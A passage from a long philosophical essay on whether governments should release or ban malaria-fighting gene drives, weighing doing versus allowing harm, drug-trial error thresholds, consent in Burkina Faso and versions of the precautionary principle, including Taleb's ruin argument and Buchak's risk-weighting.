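The duty to protect citizens doesn't cancel what a government owes to people elsewhere. Burkina Faso owes people in Ghana and Mali at least non-interference, and any gene drive it released would expose them too. Ritov and Baron describe a similar argument from 1972 about seeding hurricanes with chemicals to weaken them. Seeding might reduce the total damage but shift some of it to different people, for whom the government would then be responsible. This is a reason to compensate those people and give them a say beforehand, but the reason weakens as the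 prevented damage grows.

### When the harm is only possible

In Foot's case on the road, the rescuers are certain to kill a particular person, whereas a gene drive would create a small chance of killing unknown people. If any chance of causing a death violated someone's rights, driving would be wrong. Nearly everyone accepts that an ambulance driver may expose pedestrians to a tiny risk to get a patient to hospital, and the pedestrians might need an ambulance themselves one day.

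Defenders of the doctrine can allow for this by counting each caused death more heavily and then multiplying by its probability. If a caused death counts *k* times as much as an allowed one, the break-even probability falls by a factor of *k*. For 100 million deaths, it is 0.63% if *k* is 5 and 0.32% if *k* is 10. The judgment that rescuers may not kill one person to save five suggests that *k* is above 5, at least when the victim is certain to die. Few people have a settled view on whether *k* should be as high when the victims are unknown, the deaths are unlikely and some of those at risk stand to benefit.

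The doctrine could therefore justify refusing a gene drive with a 1% risk of disaster, even though the equal-weight calculation would accept it. The extra weight applies only to deaths that the release would cause. If the drive failed and malaria returned, many of the victims would have been in danger of malaria all along, so the government would look more like it had allowed the harm than caused it. The exception would be people who had lost their immunity because the drive had protected them.

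### When refusing is an act

The doctrine is of less use to an official who stops someone else from providing a remedy. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024) discusses Jeff McMahan's work on removing barriers to harm. In one of McMahan's cases, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter sets up a net below. An enemy of the jumper takes the net away, and the jumper dies. The enemy has clearly killed the jumper, even though the fire and the fall were already under way. If the firefighter had moved the net to catch two other people, McMahan would call that letting the jumper die, because the firefighter was withdrawing their own help.

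A government that declines to pay for gene-drive research resembles a firefighter who has no net to spare. A government that forbids a willing developer to release a working drive is closer to someone who stops the firefighter from setting up the net. The comparison isn't exact, because the drive would not yet be protecting anyone. Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is distinct from both killing and letting die. On either view, officials who block a remedy can't defend themselves by saying that malaria caused the deaths and they did nothing.

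Regulators who ban a gene drive against malaria can defend themselves by pointing to the people the drive would endanger. Stopping an ambulance that is about to run over a pedestrian does not wrong the patient inside. A ban therefore needs evidence that the drive endangers others, and this evidence must be stronger when there is stronger evidence that the drive would save lives. Burkina Faso's closure of Target Malaria's project was harder to justify on these grounds, because the modified males released there carried no gene drive.

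### Why regulators lean towards refusal

Officials also have personal and legal reasons to fear the deaths they cause more than the deaths they allow. When a regulator approves a medical product that kills people, investigators can identify the victims, trace the deaths to the product and find out who approved it. If the regulator instead delays a product that would have saved lives, nobody can tell which of the patients who died would have survived with it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, complained that congressional committees had investigated many drug approvals but never a failure to approve a drug.

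The law reinforces the distinction between causing deaths and allowing them. Ritov and Baron point out that courts hold manufacturers liable for the harm their vaccines do, but not for deciding against making a vaccine. The Sabin polio vaccine occasionally causes polio, while the Salk vaccine sometimes fails to prevent it. Courts had held the maker of the Sabin vaccine liable for the polio it caused, but nobody had sued the maker of the Salk vaccine, although the Sabin vaccine was thought to be safer overall. In 1987, the only American maker of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough set aside 70% of the vaccine's price to cover lawsuits. By then, Congress had created by law a fund to compensate injured children, so that the threat of lawsuits would not drive the remaining manufacturers out of the market.

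*When taking action means accepting responsibility* reports that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and expected to feel more to blame for side effects. This correlation doesn't show that the bias made parents reluctant to vaccinate, but it suggests that blaming people less for unlucky outcomes could matter as much as informing them about the odds.

Regulators move faster when the victims of delay are visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand quicker access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 the agency adopted rules for approving some drugs on early evidence. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs sooner when the disease had more news coverage and wealthier patient groups. The small children who will die of malaria next year can't organise a protest, and their parents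 don't yet know which children will die.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

Statistical standards for drug trials reflect regulators' caution. A useless drug will sometimes look effective by luck, and the usual standard limits the chance of approving one to 2.5%. Approving a useless drug is a Type I error, and rejecting a drug that works is a Type II error. For a trial of a given size, making one error rarer makes the other more common.

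In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would harm patients least. For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times as lenient as the standard. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the standard.

Montazerhodjat and Lo explain the method in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), an earlier version of the study. They assume that a new drug is as likely to work as not. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which they count as a harm of 0.07 per patient on a scale where death is 1. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, and they count that harm as the disease's severity. They calculate severity by adding the year's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the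 condition was, and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died from it. A larger trial makes both errors less likely, but it gives a possibly useless drug to more people and delays an effective drug for everyone else. They then compute the trial size and the limit that give the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
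|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting an effective drug harms each patient about ten times as much as approving a useless one. Suppose that companies test 1,000 useless and 1,000 effective drugs for it, with 1,027 patients in each half of every trial. If the regulator limits the chance of approving a useless drug to the usual 2.5%, it would approve about 25 of the useless drugs and reject about 190 of the effective ones. With the 27.9% limit, it would approve 279 useless drugs and reject 12 effective ones, and the total harm from both errors would be about a fifth as large.

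The best limit was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases studied. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that the usual standard, a 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, is ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. Such a disease is milder and rarer than most on their list.

A lenient limit might also change which drugs companies choose to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) estimates that companies abandon 30,000 drug candidates for every one that reaches the last stage of trials. If a trial costs $100 million and an approved drug earns $2 billion, a company would profit on average from testing a drug it knew to be useless whenever the chance of approval was above 5%. The paper therefore recommends a limit of roughly a quarter of the ratio of cost to reward, or 1.25% in this example. This is a serious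 objection to a 27.9% limit, which assumes that half the tested drugs work. That assumption would fail once companies responded to the limit.

The idea of balancing the two errors is more than 60 years old, but according to *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), drug developers have only recently begun to use it. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the FDA's 2026 draft guidance lets some companies agree with the agency on trials that don't follow the usual limit. These trials use Bayesian methods, which start from an estimate of how likely the drug is to work and revise it as results come in.

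The calculation supports only part of the case for releasing a gene drive sooner. A drug's side effects harm the patients who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a drive's worst harm could fall on people who were never at risk of malaria, and nobody could easily withdraw the mosquitoes. It would be reasonable to accept weaker proof that a drive works, since an ineffective drive would waste money and time but do little other damage, but this argument does not justify accepting weaker proof that a drive is safe.

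### Do statistical persons have weaker claims?

Regulators can't name the people who die because of a delay, and some philosophers think this matters morally as well as politically. Caspar Hare argued in 2012 that our obligations to statistical people are as strong as our obligations to anyone else. If a doctor knows which of 200 children will catch fatal malaria but has sealed the name in an envelope, the child has as much to lose as if the envelope were open. If there is no name to seal, because chance has yet to decide which child a mosquito will bite, some child will still lose a whole life, so it is hard to see why an official's obligation should be weaker. On Hare's view, the children not yet infected count in full, and so do the unknown victims of a possible disaster, once the official has allowed for its probability.

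Other philosophers compare individuals' complaints against a policy instead of adding up deaths. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints don't add up to a large one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon held that a person's complaint about a harm is no weaker merely because the harm was unlikely to happen to them. On his account, the probability of harm affects how much care others must take.

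Under this version, the children who will die of malaria without the drive have a strong complaint. Some children are certain to be in that position, though nobody knows which ones. The victims of a disaster would have an equally strong complaint, but only if the disaster happened. Because complaints are not added together, neither the size of the disaster nor the number of children saved makes a difference. An official who followed this reasoning strictly could not distinguish a disaster that killed ten people from one that killed 100 million.

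Johann Frick argued in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that complaints should depend on each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. He imagined a million children who will all die of a virus unless they receive one of several vaccines. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. Frick thinks the riskier vaccine is permissible because it is the better gamble for every child. He thinks it would be wrong to use a vaccine that fully protected 999,000 children but was certain to fail 1,000 whom doctors could identify beforehand, because those 1,000 would have no chance of benefiting.

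Frick's test can be applied to a gene drive with rough numbers. About 46 million children are born in Africa each year, and malaria kills about 440,000 African children under five, so a newborn there has about a 1% risk of dying of malaria. A drive that halved malaria deaths would cut that risk by about half a percentage point, or 1 in 200. Suppose the drive also had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that killed 100 million people spread evenly across the world. That would add a 1 in 8,000 risk of death for everyone. An African newborn would gain far more than they risked, and their complaint against a refusal would be 40 times as strong as a European's complaint against a release.

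Comparing individual complaints favours release more than counting deaths equally does. A European's complaint would outweigh the newborn's only if the probability of the disaster were above about 40%, compared with a break-even probability of 3.2% when deaths count equally. For a disaster that killed everyone, the threshold would be 0.5% instead of 0.04%. Comparing individuals ignores that billions of people would share the small risk, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. Frick treats individual complaints as one part of morality and allows the number of deaths to matter too.

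His view is less helpful to uninfected children when they compete with sick ones. A child with severe malaria may face a high chance of death without treatment today, while the drive would cut a healthy newborn's risk of death by only 1 in 200. If a minister could afford only the treatment or the drive, the sick child's complaint would be far stronger, even if the drive would save more children for the same money. Hare would reply that the newborns who would die without the drive will later be just as sick. Budgets for prevention make sense only if he is at least partly right.

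### Consent and the people who bear the risk

On Quinn's argument, each person has a say over what others may do to them, so a risk that someone has accepted is easier to justify. Patients can refuse an experimental drug, but villagers can't refuse exposure to gene-drive mosquitoes. Some people who would bear the risks of a gene drive would also gain from it, since most of its likely beneficiaries live where *Anopheles gambiae* lives. Others, such as people in nearby highlands with little malaria, might bear some of the risk and gain almost nothing.

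In November 2018, 196 countries agreed at a United Nations conference in Egypt on conditions for releasing gene-drive organisms. The conditions included seeking the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples and local communities that a release might affect, though the text qualified this with phrases such as "where applicable". The Kenyan journalist Zahra Moloo argued in Project Syndicate that Target Malaria was not close to meeting this condition in Burkina Faso, where it was preparing to release sterile male mosquitoes without a gene drive. She had travelled there twice to talk to villagers. In the centre of Bana, people with political authority knew about the project and were hostile to her. People on the outskirts knew much less, and Target Malaria was their only source of information. In nearby Nasso, the authorities had met the team but still had questions about possible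 harm. Several people she interviewed wanted the release to stop until someone had investigated the risks.

Moloo also noted that the organisation spoke of "engagement" and "community acceptance" but avoided the word "consent". Target Malaria answered that researchers need each person's consent for medical trials on individuals, but that getting it from everyone a mosquito release might affect is "not logistically possible". Moloo replied that the difficulty of asking everyone is what makes their consent so important. Wind can carry mosquitoes for hundreds of miles, so a gene drive would affect people far beyond the villages that had agreed to it.

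Moloo went there as a critic and did not conduct a survey, so her interviews can't show what most villagers thought. The sterile males also could not have spread for hundreds of miles. But she was right that people can't give informed consent if the developer is their only source of information. Other African opponents, such as the Burkinabè group Terre à Vie, have objected that foreign funders are using Africans as test subjects for a technology that nobody has tried elsewhere. This objection has a historical basis, since colonial governments and foreign companies tested medicines on Africans without their consent. But African opinion is divided. In 2018 an African Union expert panel recommended investing in gene-drive research against malaria, and many of the scientists on the projects are African.

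Supporters reply that the people who die while waiting never consented either. Zoloth (2024), in *For the Sake of 600,000 Children, Science Must Be Bold*, describes friends who ask what would happen if the mosquitoes went badly wrong. She asks in return what happens if we do nothing, and cites the 597,000 malaria deaths the WHO had just reported. Toomey, in *Malaria Eradication*, asks more harshly who would tell children with malaria that their suffering is a worthy sacrifice in a battle against imaginary diseases. He adds that the United States rid itself of malaria between 1947 and 1951 by draining swamps and spraying about five million homes with the insecticide DDT, and that Americans are in no position to deny Africa a less risky remedy.

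The American comparison is weaker than Toomey suggests. Malaria was already disappearing from the United States when the campaign began. Americans also ran the campaign on their own territory and could stop spraying whenever they wanted. The comparison does show that governments often impose public health measures on people who have not individually agreed to them, and that most people accept this if the government is accountable to them.

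The reply about the dead also leaves out the difference between dying of a disease and dying of something another person has done. Consent is normally required only for the second. The reply is much stronger against an official who blocks a remedy, because a ban is also something one person does to another. Parents who want the drive have not agreed to the ban, just as neighbours who fear it have not agreed to the release. Requiring the consent of everyone affected would forbid both choices, so it can't settle the question.

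Some collective procedure has to settle the question instead, and its result will depend on who takes part. A vote in the release villages would leave out the neighbours, and a worldwide vote would let people who have never seen a case of malaria outvote those who live with it. A fairer procedure would give more weight to the people with the most at stake on either side, mainly families in malarial regions, who would gain the most from a working drive and suffer first if malaria returned or another mosquito took over. Neighbouring governments would also need a formal say, and independent scientists would have to explain the risks. *Driven To Extinction?*, a 2016 ethics paper, asks for "full and open disclosure" about any trial and its possible effects, but argues that uncertainty alone is no reason to abandon a technology when hundreds of thousands of people die each year under the status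 quo.

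## The precautionary principle and other rules for unmeasured risks

Officials who can't estimate the probability of a disaster often turn to a rule that seems not to require an estimate. The most influential is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for restraint or protection before anyone has proved a suspected harm. West Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner in the 1970s, and the principle has since been added to the European Union's treaty. *Precautions & nature* counts at least twenty incompatible definitions, so two people can cite the principle in support of opposite policies.

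### From the Rio Declaration to a moratorium

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". States are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities". The principle doesn't prohibit any activity or assign the burden of proof. Sunstein calls versions this weak truisms, but useful ones, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

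Stronger versions drop Rio's qualifications. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued after meeting in 1998, leaves out the limit to serious or irreversible damage and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate committee that when an activity could cause significant damage, decisions should prevent it until science shows that the damage will not occur. A 1994 conference on protecting the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity.

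The draft moratorium on engineered wild species, which IUCN members narrowly rejected in 2025, cited the Rio Declaration but was much stricter. The legal scholar Richard Stewart has described a "prohibitory" version of the precautionary principle, under which regulators ban an uncertain activity unless its supporters show that it poses "no appreciable risk". The draft went further by setting no test for a developer to pass. Only a vote at a later congress could have lifted the moratorium, however strong the developer's evidence. The draft also left out Rio's requirement that measures be cost-effective, which would have obliged the draft's sponsors to consider how many people might die because of a ban on gene drives.

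### A rule that forbids every option

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out both regulating and not regulating, not that it is too cautious. He reads it as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible danger to people or the environment, however weak the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation also creates possible risks. It can deprive people of a benefit, push them towards a more dangerous substitute, or make them poorer and therefore less healthy. If any possible risk is enough to rule out a choice, these risks rule out regulating just as the original danger rules out not regulating.

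Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water involves two of these risks. A proposal to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives a year or more than a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would force some water companies to close and that their customers would dig wells containing even more arsenic. On the worst-case estimates that Sunstein cites, spending $200 million on regulation could also cause 30 to 40 deaths by reducing people's incomes. Economists dispute those estimates, but the strong version of the precautionary principle applies even when the evidence is disputed.

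Applied to malaria, the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids releasing a gene drive, because it might harm ecosystems or people. It also forbids refusing one, because children it might have saved would probably die. In practice, people who cite the principle usually reach a clear verdict. Sunstein thinks they do so by looking at only some of the risks, because they notice losses more than forgone gains, trust nature more than technology, and think of dangers that come easily to mind.

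A defender of the strong version can answer that it applies only to new activities. Releasing mosquitoes is an activity and leaving malaria alone is not, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. This avoids the contradiction, but only by relying on the moral difference between causing deaths and allowing them. That difference may justify counting a caused death several times as heavily as an allowed one, but it can't justify ignoring allowed deaths entirely, as happens when no number of lives saved can meet the burden of proof. The difference also doesn't protect a government that stops another country from releasing a gene drive, since imposing a ban is an act too.

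### When worst-case reasoning makes sense

Philosophers who defend the principle have mostly tried to say when it applies. Stephen Gardiner began in 2006 with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin alone would reject a gene drive against malaria, because a drive that fails and also does damage is worse than malaria continuing to kill people without one. The same reasoning would rule out every new medicine, since any medicine might fail and also have a side effect.

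Gardiner therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which he took from John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees them.
3. The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

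Gardiner thought climate change might meet these conditions, if rich societies could cut emissions and still live well. A gene drive against malaria fails the second condition, because the possible gain is 3.17 million lives in the example used so far. Human extinction from a modified mosquito may also fail the fourth. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle does. That may be so, but his second condition still accounts for the possible gains, which plain maximin ignores.

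Daniel Steel answered the paralysis objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring precautions to be proportional to the threat. On his account, any usable version of the principle has to state how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what precaution follows. Proportionality means that an official can't justify a precaution with a version that also counts against it, and should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

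Suppose an official proposes to forbid anything that could plausibly kill a million people. This rule might forbid the gene drive, but it can't justify a ban, because a ban could plausibly lead to 3.17 million deaths in ten years and so would be forbidden too. If the official raises the threshold to 50 million deaths, the rule would allow a ban, because malaria would kill only 6.34 million people in ten years. But to forbid the gene drive under that rule, the official needs a plausible way for modified mosquitoes to kill 50 million people, and none of the pathways that risk assessors have listed obviously leads to that many deaths.

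The verdict then depends on how strong the evidence for a catastrophic mechanism must be. If any imaginable mechanism is enough, the principle again rules out both releasing and not releasing, because people can also imagine malaria leading to a catastrophe, for example through a strain that resists every drug. If the mechanism needs scientific support, Steel's version currently permits a release. He would still ask for more limited precautions, such as a trial on a remote island or a drive that dies out after some generations.

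### Read's search for a safer alternative

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read defends a stronger principle than Steel's. He argues that it would not paralyse anyone, because precaution means choosing what is safest on balance. In his example, a person who never leaves the house for fear of traffic is not being cautious, because staying indoors for ever also ruins their health. This answers the paralysis objection, but it also grants Sunstein's main point, that the risks on every side count.

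A second objection is that the principle would make people guard against absurd threats, and Read gives the example of a Giant Pumpkin's vengeance. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, in which doubt needs grounds, just as belief does. People can tell mad threats from credible ones, and he thinks this ability is too basic to reduce to a formula. He is probably right about the pumpkin, but judgement is much less help with a gene drive. Some informed people consider ecological collapse a serious possibility and others consider it a fantasy, and his account offers no way to settle their disagreement.

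Read also argues that ignorance strengthens the case for precaution, because people who don't know how bad a harm could be can't rule out the worst. He thinks detailed forecasts are unnecessary when there is a "relatively small upside and open-endedly large downside". He includes climate change among such cases because he considers the loss of some economic growth trivial compared with the collapse of civilisation. Malaria is different, because preventing hundreds of thousands of deaths a year is a large upside.

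His best argument is that officials needn't accept the dilemma as posed. Asked to choose between genetically modified crops and heavy pesticide use, he looks for a way of farming that avoids both. Opponents of gene drives can likewise say that governments should first pay for existing nets, drugs and vaccines. Malaria funding falls about $5.8 billion a year short of the estimated need, and closing that gap would save many lives without the ecological risk of a self-spreading gene.

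That is a strong reason to close the gap, but it is a reason to refuse the drive only if somebody does close it, and funders have left it open for years. Mosquitoes and parasites are also becoming resistant to the existing tools. Read wants technologies that can spread by themselves to be tested for a very long time in closed conditions. This testing would cause no additional deaths while developers are still working on a drive. Once a drive was ready, each further year of testing would result in 317,000 more deaths in the malaria example.

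### Is a dead child an irreversible loss?

Sunstein still supported precaution in some cases. One of the two narrower rules he proposed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators expect to learn more, they should be willing to pay something to keep their options open. This rule extends Arrow and Fisher's argument about the value of waiting.

He acknowledged that every death is literally irreversible, so the rule needs a narrower meaning of "irreversible" if it is to favour one side. The word could mean losing something that nobody can replace, but that applies to a child as well as a species. In the case of *Anopheles gambiae*, the child's death is the less reversible loss, because laboratories keep living colonies of the mosquito. If a gene drive wiped out the wild population and vanished with it, biologists could in principle restore the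 species, though imperfectly, since the colonies hold only part of its natural variety.

The other possibility is that a decision is irreversible when it removes later choices. A government that refuses a drive this year can release it next year, but a government that releases one may never be able to take it back. A child's death removes every choice the child would have had but leaves the government's choices as they were. This difference supports testing a drive in stages. But the value of keeping a choice open depends on what regulators might learn and do with it, not on whether a lost ecosystem is worse than a lost child. Children die during the delay, and if regulators have no prospect of learning anything that would change their minds, the delay has no benefit to weigh against those deaths.

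Sunstein's rule for catastrophic harm has weaker and stronger versions. At a minimum, regulators should take very unlikely disasters seriously and include their knock-on effects. They may also pay a premium to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1% risk of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is only $19.80. Where regulators can't assign probabilities, he allows them to eliminate the worst of the worst-case scenarios if this doesn't require extreme sacrifices. A refusal that led to 3.17 million deaths would be an extreme sacrifice, so his rule allows an official to demand a margin of safety for the drive but doesn't support refusing it outright.

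### The ruin argument

The most ambitious defence of a strong principle comes from Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They accept that ordinary risks call for weighing costs against benefits, and they criticise people who cite the principle against local harms. Their version applies only to "ruin", a loss from which the whole system can never recover. A gambler who has lost everything can't return to the game, and an extinct species can't evolve any further. Their argument has five steps:

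1. A small risk of ruin, taken again and again, leads almost certainly to ruin.
2. Ruin lasts for ever, so its cost is infinite.
3. In a closely connected system, one harm can spread without meeting a barrier, and the largest event can outweigh all the others combined.
4. Any chance of an infinite cost outweighs any finite benefit.
5. Society should therefore refuse an action that carries a real risk of ruin, and its supporters must show with near certainty that it doesn't.

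If each exposure has an independent probability *p* of causing ruin, the probability of ruin after *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1% after 100 exposures, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. Taleb and colleagues argue that if a one-off risk seems reasonable today, the next one will too, so a society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

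The formula is correct, but it describes a constant risk that recurs forever. If each exposure carried half the risk of the one before, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total could never exceed 2 in 10,000. A society can also limit how many such risks it takes. Twenty gene drives with a 1 in 10,000 risk each would carry a total risk of about 0.2%, and the government could stop there. The argument is a good reason to judge a whole programme of releases together, with a ceiling on the total risk, but not to treat a single release as a certain disaster.

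Eventual ruin is also nearly certain whatever anyone does, because of asteroids, supervolcanoes and the ageing of the sun, so the question is how much sooner an action would bring it about. Suppose that natural causes would give humanity another million years on average. A one-off extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would then shorten that future by an average of 100 years, which is an enormous but finite loss.

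Even if extinction is treated as a finite loss, a small risk of it can outweigh the gene drive's benefits. If the population stayed at 8 billion, 100 years of humanity's future would amount to 800 billion years of life. The drive would save about 174 million years of life, assuming 55 for each malaria death prevented, so the break-even probability of extinction would be about 1 in 4,600. Anyone who gives future people full weight therefore has a strong argument against taking a real risk of extinction, but the argument applies only if there is reason to believe the risk exists.

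Treating ruin as infinitely bad weakens the argument, because a 1 in 2 chance of ruin and a 1 in 10 trillion chance then have the same infinite expected harm. An official can't prefer a safe design for a drive to a reckless one unless the safe design has no risk at all. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But an official then has to judge which probabilities are small enough to ignore, which is the judgement the argument was meant to replace.

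The third step describes a real feature of some risks. The authors compare human weights with human fortunes. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so no one person matters much to a population's total weight, but one billionaire can own more than the poorest two billion people together. Pandemics and financial crises resemble fortunes. Road accidents resemble weights, because one careless pedestrian doesn't cause others to be run over. Uncertainty matters more for pandemics and financial crises. If an assessor gives a disaster a 90% chance of killing 1 million people and a 10% chance of killing 100 million, the expected toll is 10.9 million, nearly eleven times the most likely figure.

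### Does a gene drive threaten ruin?

Taleb and colleagues discussed crops, not gene drives, but some of their objections apply even more strongly to gene drives. One is that modified crops can cross with wild plants, and nobody could then separate the two. A gene drive is built to spread this way. It is also deliberately designed from outside and lacks the long history of local trial and error that, in their view, makes traditional breeding safe.

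Other parts of their case fit much less well. They place crops under the principle partly because nearly everyone eats maize or soya, which is not a reason that applies to mosquitoes. They also describe oceans, deserts and climate differences as barriers that stop local shocks from spreading. A drive in *Anopheles gambiae* would meet such barriers, because the species lives in Africa south of the Sahara and interbreeds only with a few close relatives. The barriers are not perfect, since ships or aircraft carried one of those relatives to Brazil around 1930, where it caused a severe malaria epidemic until a campaign eradicated it ten years later.

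There is also evidence from a natural gene drive. In the twentieth century, the P element, a stretch of DNA that copies itself and so reaches more than its share of offspring, spread through wild fruit flies of one species around the world. Biologists have reported no ecological disaster from it. Taleb and colleagues would answer that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe, and that only a very long record counts. That is a fair reason not to rely too much on one case, but a natural drive that spread worldwide is still better evidence about gene drives than a general argument about connected systems.

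They state the principle for cases such as "the extinction of human beings or all life on the planet". A gene drive against malaria mosquitoes falls outside that definition unless someone can describe how losing a mosquito species could lead to the loss of humanity. In their discussion of crops, however, they use a much lower standard, under which a tendency to spread is nearly enough to bring a technology under the principle. Losing *Anopheles gambiae* would be ruin for the mosquito, but only people who give a species' survival overriding importance would treat it as a loss that no number of children's lives saved could outweigh.

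Refusing the drive seems to carry little risk of ruin on this definition, since malaria has killed people for thousands of years and its toll changes slowly from year to year. This favours Taleb and colleagues, because their rule gives an answer in this case and Sunstein's strong version does not. Their rule would not settle every case, though. Banning a technology that could prevent a pandemic, for instance, might also carry a risk of ruin, and two infinite harms can't be compared.

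They also answer the argument about deaths by comparing the claim that modified crops will prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They say hunger has other remedies, such as eating the maize that the United States turns into fuel. The comparison fails for malaria in one respect, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is only left poor, while many children will die if a malaria intervention is refused.

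### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

An official can be more cautious than an expected-death calculation would support without treating any loss as infinitely bad. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes an alternative to the strong precautionary principle that also counts the costs of precautions. In the standard theory, a rational person multiplies the utility of each outcome (how much they value it) by its probability and adds up the results. Buchak argues that people who agree on every utility and probability may still reasonably differ in how much weight they give to the worse outcomes.

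Arrange the possible outcomes from worst, *x*₁, to best, *x*ₙ. Let *u* be the utility of an outcome and *P*ᵢ the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of a choice is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

The person starts with the worst outcome, since they are sure to do at least that well, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of its probability. If *r*(*P*) = *P*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*P*) = *P*², unlikely improvements count for less and the person is risk-avoidant.

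Buchak gives the example of a student choosing between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer has a utility of 1 and a probability of 99%. Success as a musician has a utility of 10 and a probability of 10%. Failure in either is worth 0. The expected utilities are 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so music is slightly better by the ordinary calculation. Squaring the probabilities, with *r*(*P*) = *P*², changes the values to 0.98 and 0.1, which makes law much better. She considers both choices reasonable, but a student with a 98% chance of success in music would be unreasonably cautious to choose law.

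Applying the same function to the gene drive, with lives saved as utility, gives refusal a value of 0. In the worst outcome, a release saves 3.17 million people and kills 100 million, a net loss of 96.83 million. Avoiding the disaster improves this by 100 million, with probability 1 − *p*. The release is worthwhile if −96.83 + (1 − *p*)² × 100 is greater than 0, which is true when *p* is below 1.6%. This kind of caution halves the break-even probability of 3.2%, but the result is still far above 0.1%, so it does not justify refusing at that risk.

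To refuse at 0.1%, the official would need to give the worst one-thousandth of the possibilities more than 3% of the total weight. An official who applied the same attitude to money, and valued each dollar equally, would pay up to $3,170 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100,000, though the expected loss is $100. If the official used a power function like *P*², the power would have to be about 32. The official would then rather save one life for certain than take an even chance of saving a billion, which few people would call reasonable.

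Buchak adds that when officials choose on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk they don't know, they should assume those people would give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. She applies this rule to future generations and concludes that costly action against climate change is justified even if the risk of disaster is fairly small. For a gene drive, the result depends on whose risk the official considers. In the last section's example, a newborn in a malarial region is safer overall with the drive, so a cautious guardian would choose it for that child, while a guardian of a child in Europe would refuse it. The disaster counts as everyone's worst outcome only if the official calculates the risk for humanity as a whole.

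Her theory applies equally to known and unknown odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this feature, arguing that concern about bad outcomes is a better basis for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown probabilities. If that is right, the inability to measure *p* does not itself justify caution. A disaster with a known 1% chance would call for the same caution as one whose chance officials could only estimate at 1%.

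### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another departure from expected value works in the opposite direction, by treating very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, reasoning that a man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the next day and does not fear it. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a similar rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that each person has only one life, and someone who spends it pursuing tiny chances of huge rewards will almost certainly get nothing. Monton lets people choose their own thresholds and puts his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

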